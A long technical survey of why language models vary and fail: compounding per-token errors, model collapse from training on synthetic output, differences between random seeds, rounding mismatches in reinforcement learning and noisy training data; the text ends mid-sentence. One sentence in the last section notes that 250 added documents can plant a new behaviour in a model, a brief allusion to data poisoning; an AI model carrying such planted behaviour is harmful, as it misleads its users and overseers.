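With one error per thousand words, an answer of 1,000 words is correct with a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 5,000 words, the probability is 0.7%. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), he accepts that training can reduce the error rate per word, $e$. But for a 90% chance of getting 10,000 words right, $e$ would have to be about one in 95,000.

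One defence of language models relies on the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-word probabilities, so generating text word by word doesn't by itself exclude any kind of answer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this argument only shows what a perfect predictor could do. LeCun's argument is about predictors that are slightly wrong at each step.

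In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the chance of error is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. The argument needs some of these assumptions much more than others.

The assumption that errors are independent gets the most attention. In a 2024 interview recounted by Sawtell-Rickson in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called it a strong assumption, and there is evidence against it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) examined how models produce the last digit of a long answer, which can be worked out without knowing the answer's other digits. The models were more accurate and more confident about the last digit when the preceding digits were correct.

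This refutes independence but only slightly weakens the conclusion. The probability that an answer has no errors is the product of each word's chance of being right given that all earlier words were right, whether or not one error affects later ones. Dependence matters mainly when someone estimates $e$ by counting errors. If 1,000-word answers contain one error on average, but errors come in bursts of ten, then about nine answers in ten have none.

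When errors cause further errors, failure can also be more likely than LeCun's formula implies. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error raises the chance of the next one. The chance of failure at step $t$ is then about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is its starting value and $c$ is the strength of the effect. If $\bar q$ is 0.1% and $c$ is 0.01, the chance reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. Here $1 + c$ has the same role as $L$ in a rollout. The paper offers this model as an intuition and does not fit $\bar q$ or $c$ to data.

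The assumption of a constant error rate is more vulnerable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key words, such as those that settle the next step of an argument, while grammar and context almost dictate the rest. With $k$ key words out of $n$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates of key words and other words. Concentration alone doesn't help, though. If 100 of 1,000 words each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are always right, the probability of a correct answer is $0.99^{100}$, which is 37% again. The reply works only if the number of key words grows more slowly than the text. If doubling the length to 2,000 words adds just ten key words, the probability falls to 33%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 14%. Whether key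 words really become rarer in longer texts probably depends on the task. A story may settle into its plot, but a long calculation can have a decisive digit on every line.

The most serious problem for the argument is that a model can notice a mistake and revise it. People rarely need every step to be right as long as the final answer is. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such revision as routine. Miranda proposes a two-state model of a text, which is either on track or off track and has some chance of returning at each step. If the text has a 0.1% chance per word of going off track and a 5% chance per word of returning, the chance that it is on track is 98% at both word 1,000 and word 100,000. The chance that it has never gone off track by word 1,000 is still 37%, but that may not matter if it can recover.

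How much compounding errors matter depends on what counts as correct. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* states the compounding argument for tasks with a single right response, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later words never undo an earlier error. Both assumptions suit reciting a thousand digits of pi but not writing an essay, which has many acceptable versions and room to correct a statement two paragraphs later. A reply in the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that text can leave the training distribution without becoming false or incoherent.

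To correct a mistake, a model needs some information about it. Miranda is particularly interested in systems with an external checker, such as the program Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. The model can discard a rejected step and try again. Nothing similar rejects a false date in a biography, and a model caught in a loop may have very little chance of getting out. Miranda suggests comparing the two formulas by measuring how the success rate falls as answers get longer, but reports no results. LeCun's formula describes systems in which nothing checks the output, and without such measurements it doesn't establish that all language models must fail at long answers.

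### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

In model collapse, each step of the chain is a whole training run. A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. We draw 100 numbers from a true curve of variance 1 and fit a new bell curve to their average and spread. We then draw the next 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

The spread of a sample around its own average is slightly smaller than the spread around the true centre, because the average lies in the middle of the sample. For 100 numbers, the expected variance of the fitted curve is $1 - 1/100$ of the previous one. After 100 generations it is

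$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original. Even this is flattering, since a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. In half of all runs, the variance has fallen below about 13%. The centre wanders too, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

A standard correction for the small bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance. The expected variance then stays at 1, but half of all runs still end below about 36% of the starting value. Chance can raise or lower the variance, but over enough generations the reductions outweigh the increases. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the variance shrinks to zero with certainty when each generation trains only on the output of the last.

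Words disappear more abruptly. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 words. If it doesn't appear, a model fitted only to the word counts in that sample gives it a probability of zero. No later generation can produce it again, so words keep disappearing until eventually only one is left.

In the bell-curve example, the speed of collapse depends on the sample size. With 10,000 numbers per generation instead of 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of its original value. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of shrinkage is usually too slow to matter in practice. Collapse can be faster, though, because users often choose a low temperature or another setting that favours likely outputs, which removes rare cases in every generation. If this cut the variance by 10% each time,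 only 35% would remain after ten generations, however large the sample.

### From the first experiments to images and gene data

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They trained generative models, including language models, on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, summarise the results: common patterns became more common, rare ones faded and the output lost diversity.

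Their review lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. A finite sample misses rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. Real systems have all three, but the bell curve example has only the first, because the true distribution is also a bell curve and the best fit to the sample can be calculated exactly.

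Shi and colleagues found a quicker form of collapse in image generators. They started with between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and trained each new model only on images generated by the previous one. With the largest set, early models produced new images, but after several rounds later ones could only copy their training images. With the smallest set, copying began in the first round. The generated images formed tight clusters, which were easier to memorise. As the training set's variety declined, so did the distance between generated images and their nearest training images, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation with the training set's variance was much weaker. A bell curve can't show this effect because it has only one cluster.

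Collapse can also be fast when a model has more parameters than training examples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a linear model in which each generation labels new examples for the next. With so few examples, each generation can recover only the part of the original relationship that its examples determine. In the simplest case, with unrelated variables, no noise and half as many examples as variables, each generation keeps on average half of the signal's squared strength, so about 0.1% is left after ten generations.

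Zhang and Chen focus mainly on an earlier stage, when a program selects which variables to keep. They ran several selection methods on a dataset with 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements. As model-made labels replaced real ones, the methods selected different variables, and predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels. Better training later can't restore a variable discarded at the selection stage.

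### Replacing real data or adding to it

All of these chains throw away the real data after the first generation. Critics consider this unrealistic because developers can keep their old datasets, and releasing a new model doesn't remove older pages from the web. If data accumulates instead, each generation trains on the real examples and on everything produced since.

For the bell curve, if generation $k$ fits all $100k$ numbers collected so far, the expected variance is multiplied by $1 - 1/(100k^2)$. It falls by 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, and the total loss never exceeds 1.7%. A compromise is to keep the sample at 100 but draw ten of the numbers from the true curve every time.

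| Numbers used in each generation | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 from the previous curve | 37% |
| 90 from the previous curve, 10 from the true one | 95% |
| All earlier numbers and 100 from the previous curve | 98% |

When data accumulates, each generation has more to process than the last, which the table doesn't show. Generation 100 has to process 10,000 numbers. Shi and colleagues therefore also study a version that draws a fixed-size training set from all the accumulated data. They cite work in which accumulation kept the error from growing without limit, under certain conditions.

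Zhang and Chen cite a 2025 analysis by Barzilai and Shamir in which accumulation avoids collapse only if the model meets certain regularity requirements. Their own conclusion about selecting variables is similar. Keeping a fixed share of real labels preserves some of the original signal, but the sample never grows, so weak signals can remain hidden in the noise. Accumulation enlarges the sample, which helps as long as the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If the synthetic labels have reversed that ranking, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

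Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. It is irreversible in a chain that has lost its real data, since a model can't recover a word that no longer occurs in its training text. But a developer who has kept the original dataset can train on it again.

### How much synthetic data is safe

Experiments with mixtures haven't produced an agreed limit. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma language models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the previous dataset and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to 15%. This is harsher than accumulation because the original text doesn't survive the rewriting, but they still couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. They could delay collapse by ignoring, during training, words that the model already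 predicted with high confidence, which are more often machine-made. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic examples. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, but was 8 to 15% worse with more than 30%.

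These thresholds may be unreliable. Synthetic examples replaced real ones, so part of the decline may come from having less real data. Du and colleagues also write that the models' calibration worsened two to three generations before their accuracy did, a surprisingly long lead in a study that ran for at most three generations. They describe the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues as work on image generators, whereas Xie and Hu write in their review that the experiments included language models.

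Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, however, cite work in which 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse. Du and colleagues found that larger models were more robust, while Xie and Hu report that larger models can amplify the problem. Some of the disagreement arises because studies define "collapse" differently. Shi and colleagues note that some measure the loss of variance, and others the growth of error or the distance from the original distribution. A model whose error stops falling as its dataset grows has collapsed by one standard, but may still meet another that requires performance within 3% of a baseline.

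The mixing formulas also leave out selection. In the bell-curve chain, every number the model generates goes into the next training set, but developers can choose which outputs to keep. STaR, a method that Du and colleagues describe, trains a language model only on those of its own solutions to problems that pass a check for correctness. The check adds information that the model didn't supply, so the loop is no longer closed. But biased selection speeds up collapse, according to a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that Zhang and Chen cite.

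## Repeating a training run with a different random seed

In a chain of models trained on each other's output, which rare words survive depends on chance. Chance also affects a single training run, through the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers measure this effect by training the same system several times on the same data and changing only the random seed. A language model's average loss hardly changes from seed to seed, but its answers to particular questions do, and sometimes so does its score on a whole benchmark.

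### How tiny differences grow

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Training is therefore a feedback process like a rollout, and small differences can grow in the same way. A single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ is enough to show when this happens. The gradient is $aw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta a)\,w$$

If two runs start from slightly different values of $w$, each step also multiplies the gap between them by $1-\eta a$. When $a$ is positive, the loss forms a valley, and the runs move closer together because the factor is below 1, at least for a small learning rate. When $a$ is negative, the loss forms a ridge and the factor is above 1, so the gap grows, and two runs that start on opposite sides of the ridge move into different valleys. With a factor of 1.05, a gap of one ten-millionth grows to 1 in about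 330 steps.

Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a change of size $10^{-7}$ early in training was enough to produce a clearly different network later. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. We would expect this if the runs had settled into valleys by then.

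Both papers check whether two networks really differ by measuring the loss along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. If the loss rises along the way, this barrier shows that the networks lie in separate low-loss regions. But a barrier would also appear between two networks that do the same calculation with their units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after matching up the units.

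### Many models that fit the same data

Whether networks with different weights behave identically depends on how tightly the training data constrains them. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both inputs equal $y$ in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Because the inputs are always equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at the initial value set by the seed.

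| | Starting weights | Trained weights | Prediction when both inputs are 1 | Prediction when $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Seed B | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

No test set from the training distribution can distinguish the two models, because the inputs never differ from each other there. When the inputs do differ, the models produce different outputs.

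D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. If the procedure selects only on that performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary. Some of them may work well after a distribution shift, but the procedure won't necessarily return one of those.

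They contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which the training data rewards the wrong solution. They cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' own examinations, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. One would therefore expect every well-trained model to use the ink, whatever its seed. In an underspecified problem, a model could ignore the misleading feature and score just as well.

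The two failures need different remedies, and repeated runs can help tell them apart. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, then ran stress tests on them, which measure behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't. Some stress tests compare a model's accuracy on different groups of people. Others use noisier images, or change one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether it does. If all the models do equally badly, the cause is probably the data. If their results vary widely, the problem is underspecified, and a developer could use the stress test to choose among the runs.

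The study found such variation in every application it examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. But choosing among runs works only for behaviour that someone has thought to test. The study predates today's chatbots, so it can't show how large the effect is in them.

### Fifty small language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public study of seeds in language models. It extends Pythia, a family of models with openly available weights and training data. For each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, it adds nine new training runs to the original one, for fifty runs in all. Every run took 143,000 steps through the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. A new seed changed the starting weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them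 into training sequences.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent from seed to seed. Individual answers were much less so. The researchers measured agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training. With four answer options and 25% agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that the runs gave the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions.

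Two models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still disagree on many questions. Each may answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with only 48 of those correct answers in common. For the 24 questions that only one model gets right, whether a user receives a correct answer depends on the seed.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's final accuracy on four tasks with that of the other runs of the same size, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average. This rule is crude, because a bad run inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, but other methods identified the same runs. Only two runs were flagged, both with 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. Two bad runs in fifty is a low rate, but both were among the ten runs at the largest size. A rate of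 two in ten would be more worrying, but ten runs are too few to say whether larger models are more prone to this.

Measured gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues doubt that the models' biases really differed that much. They suspect that the benchmarks caused the variation, since some are small or contain poor questions. A large spread between seeds can therefore come from an unreliable test as well as from real differences between the models.

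### When runs agree and when they diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to compare the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

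which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over 4,662 positions in English text, it went through four phases.

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
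| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | The same, with better use of distant context | Falls slowly, faster in larger models |

In the third phase, the models became less like each other even as they all got better at predicting the text, because models can improve in different ways. Suppose two models start by predicting from word frequencies alone, then one learns the patterns of legal documents and the other learns those of recipes. Each model's average loss falls, but their predictions now differ on both kinds of text.

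The larger models came closer together again in the last phase, but the smallest did not and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Differences between seeds also depended on the kind of word. All runs gave similar probabilities to common words and grammatical words such as "the". The probabilities of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more, and those of rare tokens differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Facts consist largely of rare words such as names, so two models with nearly the same loss might invent different details about an obscure person, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not test that.

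### Starting weights or data order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, separated the effects of the starting weights and the data order. They trained models with 300 million weights on 16 passes through 200 million tokens of web text. Their software gave identical results whenever the starting weights and data order were both the same. They varied both in five runs, only the starting weights in another five, and only the data order in the last five.

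| What changed between the five runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

All three standard deviations are small. The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts a loss near 3.6 for such a model, so the spread is about 0.2% of the loss. More surprisingly, varying either source of chance alone produced nearly as much spread as varying both. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105.

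Five runs are too few to settle this, since they give a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. The estimate was 0.0082, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.005 and 0.024, a range that includes 0.0105. Still, the result agrees with earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, in which a small instability was enough to cause most of the variation in the final loss. The experiments with tiny perturbations would also suggest this result, because once two runs have separated, a second reason for them to separate adds little.

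Despite their similar losses, the models had learned different things. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores that several models gave each candidate token, which would have changed nothing if the models had all learned the same thing. Three 300-million-weight models combined this way had a lower loss than the researchers projected for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same text. One explanation they discuss is that the data contains many useful features and each model happens to learn only some of them. Such a large benefit may depend on their unusual setup, in which text was scarce and the models were trained on it many times.

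### Why scores vary more than the loss

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found benchmark results much less reliable than the loss figures above suggest. Random differences in the starting weights or the data order could change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as the gain many papers report for a new method. In his repeated runs, the average loss and the HellaSwag benchmark score were fairly stable, but other benchmark scores varied even when the data order was fixed.

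Test scores can differ between seeds even when the loss barely changes, partly because of how tests score answers. Suppose a model trained with one seed gives the right answer a probability of 36% and the best wrong answer 35%, and another seed reverses the two. The score for the question goes from 1 to 0, but the loss on that answer changes by only 0.03, which is negligible in an average over millions of tokens.

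If these close calls were independent, they would mostly cancel out. On a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of which were coin flips, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Swings of 4 points would be rare, which suggests that many answers change together, probably because they all require some skill or habit that the model picks up in some runs but not in others.

Skills that a model has only partly learned seem to vary most between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The average disagreement between seeds, on a scale derived from accuracy, was 0.061. For one construction that the models got right only 75% of the time, it was 0.177. Allen-Zhu offers a possible explanation. If the training data has easy and hard problems but few of intermediate difficulty, a model may learn to solve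 the hard ones only after very long training, and at an unpredictable point. When two runs stop at the same step, one may therefore have learned to solve the hard problems while the other has not.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, saw a model's habit change with the seed. They trained existing language models further to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building five more training sets to try to improve a disappointing accuracy score, then repeated an earlier run, changing only the seed.

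| Seed | Overall score | Score on logic questions | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall score moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training method that the researchers had measured. The logic test, which asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown, shows how so many answers could change at once. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3% but didn't affect the other two categories. They conclude that the model had shifted towards answering "unknown" and hadn't lost the ability to reason.

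All three runs reasoned in Greek, though, so not everything about a model varies by chance. The properties that extra training changes most strongly may be quite dependable.

### Systems that choose their own data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary training, a poor start affects which examples come next, because the agent's actions determine what it sees. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. An agent tries each once, then plays only the one that paid more, tossing a coin if the results were equal. It ends up on the worse machine 40% of the time. A model trained on 1,000 recorded plays of each machine would almost never make this mistake. The agent could correct its mistake by playing the other machine, but its policy prevents it from doing so.

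In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with a different seed each time. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of post-training for language models. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model writes the next batch of answers, so an update that makes the model worse also makes its next batch of training data worse. In some runs performance falls and doesn't recover, which researchers call training collapse.

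### Collapse from rounding errors

Since 2025, researchers have closely studied one cause of collapse, a mismatch between the two programs that run the model during training. Developers usually use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order.

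The order matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. The most common format for training language models, BF16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

Reinforcement learning methods of this kind assume that the answers come from the model that is being updated. When the programs disagree, the answers come from a slightly different model. The size of the disagreement for a token $y_t$ after the text $h_t$ is the ratio

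$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the training program's probability and $\pi_{\text{infer}}$ the generating program's. If they are 12% and 10%, the ratio is 1.2. For a whole answer the ratios multiply. Over 1,000 tokens, errors of 1% in random directions typically change the total by a factor of about 1.4. If they all went in the same direction, the factor would be about 21,000.

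A standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by its ratio. A few very large ratios could dominate an update, so developers usually cap them or leave out those tokens, as *FP8-RL* (2026) describes. Capping makes the correction inexact. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that correcting single tokens is also incomplete, because it adjusts the probability of the next token but not the probability that the model would have written the preceding text.

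These rounding errors are small, but *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) found that the numerical disagreement they create can be enough to make a training run collapse. The experiment used the same basic software for generation and training, to remove other differences between the two. It doesn't show what share of collapses in practice have this cause.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16 and recommends FP16, an older format of the same length with three more binary digits of precision. The switch virtually eliminated the mismatch in its experiments. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues against treating the mismatch as constant background noise, because it found that the mismatch changed during training and that smaller updates suppressed it. It recommends lowering the learning rate as training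 proceeds.

Both may be right. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a part that stays roughly fixed and a part that shifts as the model changes, and reports that how well each correction works depends on the source of the mismatch. A more precise number format would reduce the mismatch at its source, while a lower learning rate would limit how far training can amplify it.

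The main remedies work at different points:

| Remedy | How it helps |
|---|---|
| FP16 in place of BF16 | Makes each rounding error smaller |
| Batch-invariant routines | Add numbers in the same order however many texts the computer processes together |
| Replaying expert choices | Makes the training program use the same parts of the network as the generating program |
| Capped importance sampling | Reweights tokens on whose probability the programs disagree |
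| Lower learning rate | Makes each update smaller |

Replaying expert choices applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny change in the scores used to choose experts can send a token to a different one, so a rounding error can have a much larger effect than usual. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that the mismatch is more severe in these models for this reason.

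### Different answers at temperature zero

Rounding can also change the output of a finished model. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should produce the same text, but sometimes it doesn't. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. In BF16, token scores between 8 and 16 are rounded to multiples of 0.0625, so true scores of 12.49 and 12.52 both become 12.5, and a small error earlier in the calculation can put either token ahead. Once the program has chosen a different token, the rest of the text may differ too.

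This variation is separate from the effect of the training seed, because the weights stay the same. It is also separate from the variation users deliberately create by raising the temperature, for instance to get a model out of a loop. In 2025, He and Thinking Machines Lab developed batch-invariant routines, which stop a model's output from depending on other users' requests.

Changing the seed may have little effect on average scores. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran an 8-billion-weight model three times with different seeds at temperature zero, where there are no random draws and the seed should not affect the output. The standard deviation was at most 0.42 points on each of the five tasks tested. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, and individual answers can still change when the average is stable.

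### Comparing two methods

*VANTAGE-Bench* also warns against using these repeated tests, which ran a finished model again, to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test questions is a greater source of uncertainty. This is compatible with the findings of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained a model again. They judged the variation between training runs to be roughly twice as large as the margin from their choice of 1,000 questions, which was about 3.4 points either way.

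A researcher needs enough test questions to tell whether one finished model is better than another. Claiming that a training method is better also requires several training runs, because each run produces only one of the models the method could have produced.

If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For the Greek models $\sigma$ was about 4.4 points, so two runs of the same method would differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time. To detect a real difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each method needs about

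$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would have needed 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. These numbers are themselves rough, because the formula assumes a bell curve and they estimated $\sigma$ from three runs, two good and one bad.

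Trying many variants makes the problem worse. If 15 variants are equally good and $\sigma$ is 1 point, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.7 points above the average by luck. A team that publishes only that result will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

Repeated runs can show whether a training method's benefit depends on the seed. In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that a language model needed 33% less text to reach a given loss if it first trained briefly on artificial sequences of matching brackets. The figure for their largest model came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested the method on six languages with three seeds for each setup. In their smallest models, the method helped in all three runs for 20 of 48 setups, hurt in all three for 6, and helped in some runs but hurt in others for 22.

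If the method had no effect and the setups were independent, about 6 setups would improve every time, 6 would get worse every time and 36 would have mixed results. The method therefore probably helps on average, and 7 of the 8 English setups improved every time. But a researcher who did a single run on Czech or Dutch could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) then tested the method on models with up to 7 billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text. The average score on general benchmarks improved at all 14 points checked in the three longest comparisons. The points within each comparison come from the same pair of runs, so they are weaker evidence than 14 separate comparisons would be. The researchers called an improvement stable if it exceeded its own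 variation over the second half of training. This doesn't measure variation between seeds either, because a run keeps the same seed throughout.

The researchers had the resources to repeat only one comparison, using models with 3 billion weights and three seeds. The general improvement persisted, but the difference in grammar scores changed sign. In one of the longer comparisons, the method was 3.0 points ahead on grammar after 21 billion tokens but 15.5 points behind after 100 billion. A researcher with only one run could have used the grammar score to argue for or against the method.

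A few runs can be enough when the effect is large compared with the variation between seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-weight model on each with five seeds. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004, so the difference was about three times the standard deviation. Every run with the better text outscored every run with the other. If the text made no difference, the chance that a group named in advance would take all five top places would be 1 in 252. Because training is expensive, the researchers measured the variation only at their smallest model size, which they describe as common practice.

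### From small models to frontier ones

None of these studies repeated the full training of a frontier model, and the evidence from smaller models is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models agreed more across seeds at the end of training. If that trend continued, a frontier model's predictions would depend less on its seed. But the largest models behind that trend had 410 million weights, and the only two unstable runs in *PolyPythias* were of models that size.

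Small models also can't show how chance affects abilities they don't have. On several of the tests in *PolyPythias*, every model did no better than guessing, so differences between seeds didn't reflect ability. Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-weight models could only guess at questions that required two simple steps of reasoning. He reports that differences between network designs became clearer in early experiments with up to 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens. This suggests that noise is smaller relative to real effects in larger runs, at least for the skills he tested. But a larger model will have only partly learned other skills, and those may depend on the seed instead.

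The pretraining studies don't cover post-training either. A frontier model usually goes through a long phase of reinforcement learning, where its own answers become its training data. Even if several such models were nearly identical after pretraining, this phase could make them diverge.

Outside researchers have little chance of checking how much results vary with the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-weight models that differ only in their starting weights, but the models' creators haven't released them. A developer can directly test the one model it releases, whatever its seed, but it is harder to predict whether the next model trained by the same method will pass the same tests.

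## Experiments that alter the training data

Retraining a system with a new seed changes the chance events but keeps the data fixed. Researchers can instead keep the training method fixed and corrupt some of the examples, or add new ones, to see what changes. A language model can tolerate random words in place of half of its training answers, yet adding 250 documents to billions of words of training data can give it a new behaviour.

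### Random errors

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. At a chosen share of positions, they replaced the token the model had to predict with one picked at random from the vocabulary, leaving the preceding text intact. They trained for longer when there was more noise, so that every model was trained on the same number of correct examples.

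With half of the answers wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Peng and Jin call this increase modest. It means that the typical probability the model gave to the right token fell by about half, from 5.7% to 2.8%.

We would expect roughly this from a model that had learned its training data well. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model trained on clean text gives to a token $x$. If a share $e$ of the answers is random and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the best prediction for the noisy data is

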